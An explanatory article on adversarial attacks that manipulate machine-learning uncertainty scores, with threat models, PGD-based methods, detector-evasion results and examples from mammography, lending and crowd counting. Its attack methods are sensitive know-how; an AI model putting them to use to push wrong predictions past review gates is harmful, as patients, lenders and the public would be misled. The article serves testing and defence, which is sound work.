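# Attacks on uncertainty estimates: how to define, test and judge the reliability of a model's uncertainty scores

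## Uncertainty scores and the decisions that rest on them

An uncertainty score is a number that a machine-learning system attaches to a prediction, and it should rise with the chance that the prediction is wrong. High confidence means low uncertainty. People and software use these scores to decide which predictions to accept and which to check. An attacker can target the score without changing the prediction. An overconfidence attack lowers the score so that a doubtful prediction passes as safe, while an underconfidence attack raises it so that sound predictions are sent for checking.

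### The prediction, the score and the gate

In *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a simulated breast screening programme in which software reads some exams alone and passes the rest to two radiologists. Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands ran the simulation on 41,469 past mammography exams. For each exam, the model produces a probability of malignancy, and a threshold turns that probability into a prediction: recall the woman for further tests, or do not. The model also produces an uncertainty score, which estimates how uncertain the probability is. A gate compares this score with a second threshold. If the uncertainty is low enough, the prediction stands and no radiologist looks at the exam. Otherwise two radiologists read it, as they would in the ordinary programme.

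The researchers chose the thresholds on half of the data and tested them on the other half. With the gate, the software decided 38% of exams alone, and the results changed little. There were 23.6 recalls and 6.6 detected cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 under standard double reading. The uncertainty score was also informative. Among exams that passed the gate, a random exam with cancer had a higher malignancy score than a random exam without it 96% of the time, compared with 87% among the uncertain exams.

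Two women in the study show how the gate works. One, aged 67, had an invasive cancer, and the model gave her exam a malignancy score of 40, too low for a recall. The uncertainty was 0.86, so the gate would have sent the exam to the radiologists, both of whom had detected the cancer. The other, aged 52, had an early, non-invasive cancer, a malignancy score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57. The gate would have treated that prediction as certain, and the hybrid programme would have missed her cancer. The model made the same wrong prediction for both women. An attacker able to lower the first woman's uncertainty from 0.86 to 0.57 could have kept her exam from the radiologists without changing the prediction.

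Real gates take several forms. Vara, the commercial mammography system in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, gives each exam two suspicion scores, one for ruling cancer out and one for ruling it in, but no separate uncertainty score. If neither score is enough to classify an exam, Vara marks it "unclassified" and radiologists read it. The gate in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) ranks retinal scans by uncertainty and refers a set share of them, the most uncertain, to an expert, rather than using a fixed threshold. If somebody tampers with the scores and raises many of them, a fixed threshold lengthens the doctor's queue. A fixed share keeps the queue the same length, but each scan pushed into it displaces another that may have needed the attention more.

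*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package for this kind of work, keeps the same parts separate. One component represents what the model does not know, another reduces that to a number, and a third decides whether to answer or abstain. Testers need this separation too, because the gate that makes the final decision can fail while the model's accuracy stays unchanged.

### Two sources of uncertainty

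Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a handwritten character that could be the digit 5 or the letter S. The two can look so alike that the image doesn't show which one was written, and training the model on more characters will not remove the uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data reduces it. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes a classifier trained on 100 dogs and one cat. It does reasonably well on dogs but fails on many cats, and its confidence on cats is very low. Retraining it with more cat pictures raises both its accuracy and its confidence on cats.

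The distinction between the two is less clear than the examples suggest. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can fall on either side depending on the type of model and the features it receives. If the classifier is given the whole word around the ambiguous character, for example, much of the "irreducible" uncertainty may disappear.

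### How the common scores work

The uncertainty score that takes the least computation needs only an ordinary neural network classifier, whose final layer outputs one raw number per class. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, which gives positive values that add up to one. The largest value, called the top softmax probability, measures confidence, and one minus that value is the uncertainty score.

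Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a classifier's top softmax probability is good for ranking predictions but poor as a literal probability. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, a random correct prediction had a higher top probability than a random wrong one 93% of the time (the AUROC). But the wrong predictions still had an average top probability of 80%, so the classifier was poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence did not match its observed accuracy. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise a top probability of 91%. The exponential in the softmax is part of the cause. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the raw numbers gives a top probability of 0.88, and a gap of 4 gives 0.98, so modest changes inside the network can turn an uncertain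 prediction into a nearly certain one.

Entropy uses the whole set of probabilities instead of the largest alone:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

A scan classifier with the classes normal, benign and malignant might output probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the three terms −p log p are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230, and they add up to an entropy of 0.80. The entropy of three classes ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log 3, about 1.10, when all three are equally likely.

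| Normal, benign, malignant | One minus top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.70, 0.30, 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.10 |

The two middle rows have the same top probability but different entropies. A gate that defers cases with an entropy above 0.7 would accept one and defer the other, while a gate on top probability would treat them the same. The mammography researchers compared several scores and chose an entropy computed from the average malignancy score of the most suspicious region.

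Both of these scores are computed from a single set of probabilities, and a model can be confident for bad reasons. Other methods measure how much the answer depends on arbitrary details of the model. Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on at prediction time, so that the same input gives a slightly different output on every pass. This method, called Monte Carlo dropout, uses the average over the passes as the prediction and their variance as the measure of uncertainty. Suppose five passes give a scan malignancy probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. The mean is 0.7 and the variance 0.02. Five passes that all land between 0.69 and 0.71 could have the same mean with a variance below 0.0001. The number of passes varies between studies. *Calibrated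 and uncertain* (2025) used 200 and found no significant difference with 50 or 500.

A deep ensemble replaces the random passes with separate networks, typically five, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and their disagreement is the uncertainty score. Disagreement can be measured as the variance of the outputs, or as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose one network is certain that a scan is benign and another is certain that it is malignant. The averaged prediction gives each class 0.5 and has an entropy of 0.69, while each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 0.69. If both networks instead give each class 0.5, the averaged prediction is the same but the disagreement is 0. By convention, the disagreement represents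 epistemic uncertainty and the average entropy of the individual predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty.

Gillis and Trappenberg's survey treats ensembles as the benchmark for quality. Independently trained networks reach distinct solutions, whereas dropout passes stay close to one solution and tend to understate uncertainty far from the training data. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computing as a single network.

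Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, gets by with one network and one pass. The network turns an input into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. Each class has a centre in that space, which training keeps up to date with a moving average over the class's examples. For each class the method computes

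K = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d² is the squared distance from the input's features to the class centre, averaged over the dimensions, and σ sets the scale. K is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. The class with the largest K is the prediction, and, in the form that *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) uses, one minus that K is the uncertainty. With σ at 0.1, an input at a distance of 0.1 from the nearest centre has an uncertainty of 0.39, and one at twice the distance has 0.86. The prediction and the score therefore depend on the same distances, so moving an input closer to its nearest centre lowers the uncertainty directly.

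More complex methods do not always give more useful uncertainty scores. Hofman and colleagues compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A single model was highly competitive at withholding the predictions most likely to be wrong, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at spotting images unlike the training data. Whichever score a system uses, its designers can check the prediction against a label but have no recorded true value for the uncertainty.

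Models that write text need other scores, because one meaning can take many wordings and the number of possible answers has no limit. Four kinds are common:

- Token probability: the probability the model gave to the words, or pieces of words, that it produced, usually averaged over the length of the answer.
- Hidden-state probes: a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right.
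- Agreement between samples: the model answers the same question several times, and uncertainty rises with the number of different meanings among the answers.
- Stated confidence: the user asks the model how sure it is, in words or as a percentage.

Gillis and Trappenberg regard most current uncertainty scores for language models as heuristics. These scores can correlate with errors, but the correlation is not guaranteed to hold for a new model, prompt or subject.

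### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to change the model's output. In the usual notation, the attacker adds a perturbation δ to an input *x*. Most research concerns perturbations that change the predicted label, but the same technique works on any number the model computes from its input, including an uncertainty score.

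The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. For images, the most common rule limits each pixel value separately. Red, green and blue values usually range from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Because each value has its own limit, the attacker may change every value in the image at once. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 150,000 small changes, all of which can push the output in the same direction.

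Choosing those changes at random would achieve little. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard search method, chooses them in a loop, which Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) set out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*:

1. Compute the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move.
2. Move every value a small fixed step in that direction.
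3. Pull any value that has left the budget back to its edge, then start again from the altered image.

With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a value of 120 that the gradient keeps pushing upwards goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and stays there. An attacker who wants a wrong label follows the gradient of the model's classification error to increase that error. One who wants false confidence uses the gradient of the uncertainty score to lower the score, and one who wants false doubt uses it to raise the score. Computing the gradient directly requires full access to the model's internals (white-box access). An attacker with only black-box access must estimate the gradient by sending queries or take it from a substitute model.

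Adversarial training, the standard defence against attacks that make a model predict the wrong label, uses a search of this kind. For each training example, it looks for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the model's error, then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error on the perturbed examples. It repeats both steps until training ends.

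## Setting out who attacks an uncertainty score, and why

A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In most threat models in machine learning, the attacker wants a wrong prediction. Early research on attacks and uncertainty used the same kind of threat model, with the uncertainty score as a way to detect attacks.

### Uncertainty as a detector of adversarial inputs

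In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial image lies outside the region that real images occupy, so a model should be unsure about it. They measured uncertainty as the variance of the model's predictions over 50 dropout passes, and combined it with a density measure that compares the image's features with those of training images in the predicted class. The combined detector ranked a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary or noisy one 92.6% of the time on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 85.5% of the time on CIFAR-10.

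They also ran one attack on CIFAR-10 in two versions. The first stopped as soon as the predicted label changed, and it raised the uncertainty of 83.4% of the images. The second kept pushing well past that point and raised the uncertainty of only 4%. A model tends to be unsure about an image that has just crossed the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, but it can be very sure about one that lies far beyond it. The uncertainty score alone would therefore have missed most of the images from the second version, though the density measure still reacted to them.

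Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors, one of which used the dropout score alone. For this one, they used 30 passes and flagged an image when its uncertainty was above 0.02. On MNIST, it caught 96% of the examples from two simple attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal images. When they used a stronger attack that took no account of the detector, it caught 75% of the examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

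They then attacked with full knowledge of the detector. They first added the uncertainty score to the attacker's objective, but the detector still caught 60% of the examples. The score was hard for the search method to optimize, so the search rarely found a good perturbation. Next, they drew a set of networks, each with a different fixed dropout pattern, and looked for one perturbation that made all of them predict the same wrong label. The variance is small when all the networks agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

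The attack needed larger changes, which Carlini and Wagner measured by the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes (the L2 distance). On MNIST the average rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10 it grew about fivefold, to 1.1, and was still invisible. They called this detector the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken". In the original paper, the detector rejects inputs above the threshold, and the 96% is for MNIST. Ledda and colleagues' 2023 account says that it rejects inputs below the threshold and gives the 96% as a CIFAR-10 result.

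Support for the idea continued for a while. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, studied Gaussian processes, which consider many functions consistent with the training data and use the spread of those functions' predictions as the uncertainty. Even untuned thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many of their scenarios. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) added supporting evidence but also identified regions where dropout underestimates uncertainty.

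Later that year, largely the same team reached the opposite conclusion. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, looked for the smallest perturbation δ that met two conditions:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

Here the confidence is in the wrong class. The attack worked on every example against a Gaussian process classifier, although the confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948. Bayesian neural networks, which represent uncertainty about their own weights, were often confident when they misclassified the same altered inputs and sometimes unsure when they classified them correctly. The tasks were small, such as telling a 3 from an 8, and the Gaussian process was trained on only 750 samples. Even so, Grosse and colleagues concluded that such uncertainty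 measures cannot serve as a defence.

### When the score is the target

In all of this work the attacker wanted a wrong label, and the score was an obstacle. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made the score the target and left every predicted label alone. Ledda and colleagues set out a general threat model in 2023, in which the attacker solves

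minimise γ · U(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

where U is the uncertainty score. Setting γ to 1 gives an overconfidence attack, and setting it to −1 gives an underconfidence attack. The correct label does not appear in the formula, and neither does the predicted one. A threat model written for misclassification would count this attack as a failure whenever the label stayed the same.

The attacker also needs a smaller change, because the prediction doesn't have to cross a decision boundary. Suppose a two-class model gives a top probability of 0.95, and a gate accepts anything above 0.90. The model's two raw outputs (logits) then differ by 2.94. The attacker must close that whole gap to change the label, but only has to shrink it by about a quarter, to below 2.20, to make the gate defer the prediction. An attack with a budget too small to change any labels can therefore still do damage, and a test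 that starts at the budgets common in misclassification research may miss it.

Overall accuracy does not reveal an attack that changes only confidence scores either. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, of which 800 are correct, and a gate accepts the 500 most confident. Before the attack, 10 of the accepted predictions are wrong, an error rate of 2%. An inversion attack, which lowers confidence on correct predictions and raises it on wrong ones, could raise that to 100, or 20%, while accuracy over all 1,000 predictions stays at 80%. Galil and El-Yaniv count this among the attack's main advantages, but it helps only against someone who monitors overall accuracy, since the error rate among accepted predictions would reveal the attack. Calculating that rate requires the true outcomes, however, and a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

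An attack on an uncertainty score can partly succeed, unlike an attempt to change a label, which either succeeds or fails. Galil and El-Yaniv argue that an attack on the score does harm as soon as one wrong prediction ends up with higher confidence than one correct prediction. Whether it does depends on the gate. If the gate accepts a fixed share of cases, the wrong prediction can take the correct one's place. If it uses a fixed threshold, the change in order affects no decision unless one of the two scores crosses the threshold.

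### What the tester writes down

**Direction.** Ledda and colleagues class the overconfidence attack as a violation of *integrity*, because the system keeps running but its users accept wrong predictions and predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which they should have doubted. They class the underconfidence attack as a violation of *availability*, because users stop using the output when every prediction looks uncertain. An inversion attack does both kinds of damage. An attacker can also randomise the scores, raising some and lowering others until they carry no information about errors. Ledda and colleagues define the attacker's aim as breaking the statistical link between uncertainty and error, which includes randomising, but their formula pushes every score the same way, so it doesn't cover randomising.

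Ledda and colleagues let the attack change the model's prediction. Galil and El-Yaniv fix the predicted label, and their method halves the perturbation whenever the label changes. To fix the prediction of a model that writes text, the tester must also decide whether the answer has to stay the same word for word or only keep its meaning. Letting the prediction change gives the attacker more options, but it mixes damage to the prediction with damage to the score, as when an altered input gets a new, wrong label with low uncertainty.

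**Knowledge of the correct answers.** An attacker needs the correct answers for inversion, but not for a plain overconfidence or underconfidence attack. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that these answers may be hard to get at scale, and suggest using a second accurate model to guess them. They also describe an attacker who ignores the correct answers and raises confidence on one label while lowering it on another.

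*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates black-box attackers who receive the model's confidence scores from those who receive only the predicted labels. This distinction matters more for attacks on uncertainty scores than for other attacks, because the scores show the attacker how well each attempt worked. Hiding the scores does not fully protect a system, since the black-box attacker in Galil and El-Yaniv's experiments saw only labels and worked out the perturbations on substitute models.

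Carlini and Wagner also distinguish attackers by what they know about the detector. The weakest does not know that a detector exists, the next knows what kind it is but not its parameters, and the strongest knows everything. For an uncertainty score, the tester should record whether the attacker knows which score the gate uses.

Most of the research assumes that the attacker can change the input, but which changes are possible depends on where the attacker can make them. Galil and El-Yaniv's smallest limit on the change to a pixel value was 0.00005 on a scale from 0 to 1, about an eightieth of one step in an 8-bit image. Saving the image to an 8-bit file would round that change away, so the attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the software has opened the file. An attacker who can only change the scene in front of a camera is limited to cruder methods, such as the stickers that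 researchers have put on road signs to mislead classifiers.

Other attackers have access to the training data, the model or its source code. Vassilev and colleagues mention the random number generator as code that an attacker might modify. Monte Carlo dropout uses this generator to choose which parts of the network to switch off on each pass. If it chose the same parts every time, all the passes would agree and the variance would be zero for every input.

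The same change in an uncertainty score has different effects depending on whether the score is used by a gate with a fixed threshold, a gate that passes a fixed share of cases, or a person. The tester should state who or what uses the score and what decision follows, because these determine how large a change has to be to matter.

### A loan approver and a crowd counter

Galil and El-Yaniv describe a company that lends to the applicants whom its model most confidently expects to repay. The attacker wants to bankrupt the company by getting it to lend to as many future defaulters as possible. Galil and El-Yaniv do not say how the attacker reaches the applications, but the attacker could be a broker who submits many of them. An application is a table of incomes, debts and dates, so a limit designed for changes to images makes no sense here. The tester should instead list which fields the broker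 can change and by how much, excluding those the lender verifies.

The crowd counter in Ledda and colleagues' paper estimates the number of people in live surveillance video for police officers and gives a 95% confidence interval for each count. In very poor light the interval should widen, and officers disregard the count when it does. Suppose 5,200 people are in a square at dusk and the tool reports 4,000, with an interval from 2,500 to 5,500. An attacker could leave the count unchanged but narrow the interval to between 3,900 and 4,100, so that the officers trust a figure that is 1,200 too low. Ledda and colleagues warn that this raises the odds of casualties.

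A count has no label or decision boundary, so "unchanged" needs a tolerance, such as 1% of the original count. An attacker who wants to invert the scores also needs a definition of "wrong". Galil and El-Yaniv suggest treating a numerical prediction as wrong when its error exceeds a threshold, such as the median error on a validation set.

The table gives an entry for each item on the list in both cases. The aims and most of the directions come from the two papers, and the other entries are reasonable choices for a first test.

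| Choice | Loan approver | Crowd counter |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Push the lender towards bankruptcy | Make officers trust a count that is too low |
| Direction | Inversion | Overconfidence |
| Prediction | Label fixed | Count fixed to within 1% |
| Correct answers | Label-aware, with a second model guessing who will default | Label-free |
| Knowledge | Black-box, sees only decisions | White-box, as the worst case |
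| Access | Unverified fields in the application | Video frames on their way to the model |
| Reader | A gate with a fixed threshold | Police officers who read the interval |

The loan case also has a label-free version, in which the attacker raises confidence on every approval and lowers it on every refusal. This version is easier to carry out, and the tester should run it too, because the label-aware version assumes the attacker can predict defaults about as well as the lender can.

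### Why an attacker might not simply change the prediction

Galil and El-Yaniv give three reasons why someone who can alter the loan applications might attack the model's confidence, even though turning refusals into approvals looks more direct. Changing labels takes larger perturbations, which commercial filters detect more easily. It also lowers the accuracy the company monitors. Finally, an input that has just crossed the decision boundary may have high uncertainty, so the gate could stop it anyway.

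The last of these replies holds only for an attacker with a small budget. In Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the attack that stopped at the boundary usually raised uncertainty. The attack that continued past it rarely did, but it needed an average L2 distance of 2.14, compared with 0.48 for the attack that stopped. Carlini and Wagner likewise got misclassified inputs past the dropout detector by making larger changes. If the attacker has a large budget and nobody monitors accuracy, the objection is right, and changing the prediction is probably the better attack.

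A real case partly supports the reply. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that passes uncertain cases to security analysts. Researchers examined 4,600 of these cases and found 100 adversarial examples made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. The detector had sent those pages to analysts because it was uncertain about them, whereas an overconfidence attack would have aimed to keep them out of the queue. However, the sample included only uncertain cases, so it doesn't show how many pages got through with high confidence.

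The objection also assumes that the attacker needs to change the prediction. The crowd counter's estimate is already too low, so the attacker only has to lower its uncertainty score. An attacker may also want to waste people's time. Ledda and colleagues give the example of a doctor who checks uncertain tumour predictions more carefully, so that raising the uncertainty adds work even when every prediction is right. A tester should therefore attack both the prediction and the score, using the same budget for each. The attack on the score deserves most attention where budgets are small, where somebody checks the predictions separately, or where the model already makes the errors the attacker wants.

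### The attack in NIST's taxonomy

The current final edition of Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy has no index entry for manipulating uncertainty or confidence. For models that make predictions, the taxonomy lists evasion and several kinds of poisoning as attacks on integrity. Under availability, it lists poisoning and energy-latency attacks, which a user can mount by querying the model. It defines evasion by a change in the classification, so an attack that leaves the prediction unchanged does not count as evasion.

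The broader categories fit better. NIST defines an availability attack as interference with other users' timely and reliable access to a service, so an underconfidence attack that floods a review queue is an availability attack. An integrity violation makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce predictions that suit the attacker. An overconfidence attack meets the first part of that definition but need not meet the second, because it can leave the predictions unchanged.

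NIST (2026) released a draft successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agentic systems, which can take actions as well as produce answers. Neither the announcement nor the draft's abstract mentions uncertainty scores. A tester who builds a plan from the 2025 index will have to add this attack by hand, and can file it under integrity or availability depending on its direction.

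## Deciding when an uncertainty estimate is wrong

Suppose a model predicts with a confidence of 0.7 that a scan is benign, and the scan turns out to be benign. That doesn't show that 0.7 was the right confidence, because the same outcome would also fit 0.6 or 0.99. To show that an attack made a score wrong, a tester must first choose a standard for wrongness, and the same score can be wrong by one standard but not by another.

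*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) calls the probability of a one-off event "fundamentally unknowable". It compares two imaginary worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God chose a random set of days before the start of time, and rain is certain on those days and impossible on the rest. The weather records look the same in both worlds, so they can't show whether 50% was the right forecast for any particular day.

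Averages over similar cases don't determine an individual's true probability either. A life insurer can measure the death rate among 65-year-old women with high blood pressure, but a customer in that group also belongs to groups defined by her weight, job and vaccination status. Each group has its own death rate, and the insurer can't tell from the data which rate is hers. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes the practical alternative of comparing forecasts with outcomes without claiming that true probabilities exist.

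### Standards based on outcomes

**Ranking.** Galil and El-Yaniv define the best possible confidence score by the order in which it puts predictions:

confidence(x₁) ≤ confidence(x₂) if and only if P(wrong on x₂) ≤ P(wrong on x₁)

Under this standard, a score is wrong when it ranks a riskier prediction above a safer one. The values don't have to be interpretable as probabilities and could range from −50 to 3,000. Testers can't observe the error probabilities in the formula, so they check whether correct predictions tend to rank above wrong ones. Ledda and colleagues similarly treat an uncertainty score as more correct the more strongly it correlates with misclassification.

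*Position* (2026), a critique of uncertainty scores for language models, objects that this correlation is only a proxy, because nobody can observe the uncertainty a model ought to express. The proxy also depends on whoever marks the answers, so unreliable marking makes the verdict on the score unreliable.

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) treats a model as calibrated if a share *q* of its predictions with confidence *q* are correct. If a model gives 200 predictions a confidence of 0.9 and only 150 (75%) are correct, its confidence on that group is 15 percentage points too high.

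*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes several versions of this requirement for models with more than two classes. Joint calibration applies to the whole list of probabilities, classwise calibration to each class separately, and top-label calibration only to the predicted class. The version tested affects which attacks can be found. Suppose a model gives a scan probabilities of 0.70 for normal, 0.10 for benign and 0.20 for malignant, and an attacker changes them to 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. A test of top-label calibration would miss the attack because the top probability is unchanged.

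A calibrated model's scores can also be far off for individual cases. In an example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, a calibrated model gives a group of people a cancer risk of 0.6, and 60% of them have cancer. But everyone in one subgroup has it, compared with only 20% of the other, so the score is too low for the first subgroup and too high for the second. They call this error the grouping loss. A tester can't measure all of it, but can find part of it by splitting cases with the same score into regions. If the model is right 60% of the time in one region and 80% in another, a score of 0.7 is wrong for both.

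**Coverage.** Some systems express uncertainty as a set of possible labels, such as "benign or malignant", and a larger set means more doubt. Conformal prediction uses a separate batch of labelled examples to decide how large the sets must be to contain the true label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The sets are wrong if they contain the true label less often than that.

This coverage is also an average. A method could cover 82% of one group and 98% of another equally large group, and reach 90% overall. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns of such uneven coverage. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note that exact guarantees for an individual are impossible without assumptions about the data distribution. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) restates this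 limit for any finite set of calibration examples.

### Standards for a single input

A tester can also compare the score on an altered input with the score on the original. This stability test needs no correct labels and works on a single image, but it assumes that the original score was right. If the model was overconfident on the original, an attack that lowers its confidence may make the score more accurate, but the test would still count the change as damage.

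Outcomes over a large group of cases can show that an uncertainty estimate is wrong. Roth and colleagues show that when two models of individual probabilities disagree substantially over many cases, one can find a large group for which they predict different averages, and the outcomes in that group will show that at least one model is wrong. The scores before and after an attack can be treated as two such models. Suppose a tester alters 400 images without changing any predictions, and the average confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.95. If 284 of the predictions are correct, or 71%, the altered scores are wrong. If 380 are correct, or 95%, the original scores were too low and the attack happened to correct them.

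For a few kinds of data, the tester can compare a score with a known probability. With synthetic data, the tester knows the probability because they wrote the rule that generates the labels. For real images, the closest substitute is to have many people label each image. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) did this for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. In that study, 2,571 people each sorted 200 images into the ten classes. Removing 14 people who failed attention checks left 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image, which form the dataset CIFAR-10H. If 36 of 51 people call an image a cat and 15 call it a dog, the reference probability for "cat" is 0.71. A model that predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.99 is overconfident, even though its label is right.

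Peterson and colleagues treat the human shares as an estimate of the true probabilities, but the two can differ. The animal in the photograph was either a cat or a dog, and the human share measures how ambiguous it looked to people who saw it at 32 by 32 pixels. A network might pick up evidence they missed. The estimate is also rough, because with 51 people and a true share of 0.70, the observed share would fall between about 0.57 and 0.83 in 95% of samples. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) reports that a few annotators per item are enough to train a model to match the human shares, but many are needed to train it to rank items by uncertainty.

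People also have little doubt about how to label most CIFAR-10 images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) computes a label uncertainty score from the human labels and finds that more than 80% of the images score below 0.1. CIFAR-10H therefore has relatively few images on which a model's uncertainty should be high.

Disagreement between people affects calibration and coverage too, because the tester must decide which answer counts as correct. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every item, and a model always picks the majority answer with a confidence of 0.6. If the tester counts the majority answer as correct, the model is right every time and looks badly underconfident. If the tester draws one person's answer at random, the model is right 60% of the time and is perfectly calibrated. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans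 Disagree*, argue against using the majority answer and instead compare the model with the human judgments on each item. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) keeps calibration as a measure but draws the correct answer at random from people's answers.

The choice of ground truth had a large effect in a dermatology study, *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023). Prediction sets calibrated on a single voted diagnosis per case covered only 62% of expert opinion on average, against a target of 73%. Calibration that accounted for disagreement among the experts improved coverage but increased the average set size from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions.

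### Where the standards disagree

Three cases show how much depends on the choice of standard.

In the first case, a model is right 80% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.8. The score is calibrated, but it cannot be used to rank predictions, so a gate that uses it must accept all of them or none. The score is also stable, since no attack on the input can change it.

In the second case, an attacker squeezes all the scores towards 1 by replacing each confidence *c* with 0.9 + 0.1*c*. A confidence of 0.5 becomes 0.95, and 0.9 becomes 0.99. The order stays the same, so a gate that accepts the most confident half of the predictions makes the same decisions. But the scores are no longer calibrated, and a gate with a threshold of 0.9 now accepts everything.

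In the third case, someone alters a clear handwritten 5 until it could pass for an S, and the uncertainty score rises. The stability test counts this as a successful underconfidence attack, although the altered image deserves more doubt. To check whether an altered image is ambiguous, the tester could ask people to label it and see whether they disagree. The CIFAR-10H labels can't be used for this, because people gave them for the original images. The problem is small when the perturbation is invisible, since people would label both versions alike, but it matters more for large perturbation budgets and for visible changes such as blurring or stickers.

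| Standard | Constant score of 0.8 | Scores squeezed towards 1 | Higher uncertainty on a newly ambiguous image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Wrong | Right | Can't judge one image |
| Calibration | Right | Wrong | Can't judge one image |
| Stability | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Human label shares | Wrong for most images | Wrong for most images | Right, if people's answers also split |

Neither ranking nor calibration can be used to assess the uncertainty score of a single input, because ranking requires at least two predictions and calibration requires many predictions with similar scores. But an attack usually alters one input at a time to push its score up or down. Obadinma and colleagues, for example, raise or lower the confidence of each input separately and then measure calibration over the whole dataset.

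The change in one score is therefore only a proxy for the damage to the full set. Suppose a correct prediction has a confidence of 0.7 and a wrong one has 0.6. Raising both by 0.2 keeps their order, while raising only the wrong one reverses it. An overconfidence attack can also improve calibration if the model was already underconfident. A tester should report both how far the individual scores moved and how ranking or calibration changed across the full set.

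### Why epistemic uncertainty is harder to judge

The standards so far mostly concern the chance that a prediction is wrong. Epistemic scores, such as the variance over dropout passes, are meant to measure how much the model doesn't know. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) distinguishes three levels. People can observe the label. The probability of each label, given the input, has a true value in this framework, although nobody can observe it. The model's uncertainty about that probability has no true value, because it depends on the model's assumptions and prior knowledge as well as on the data.

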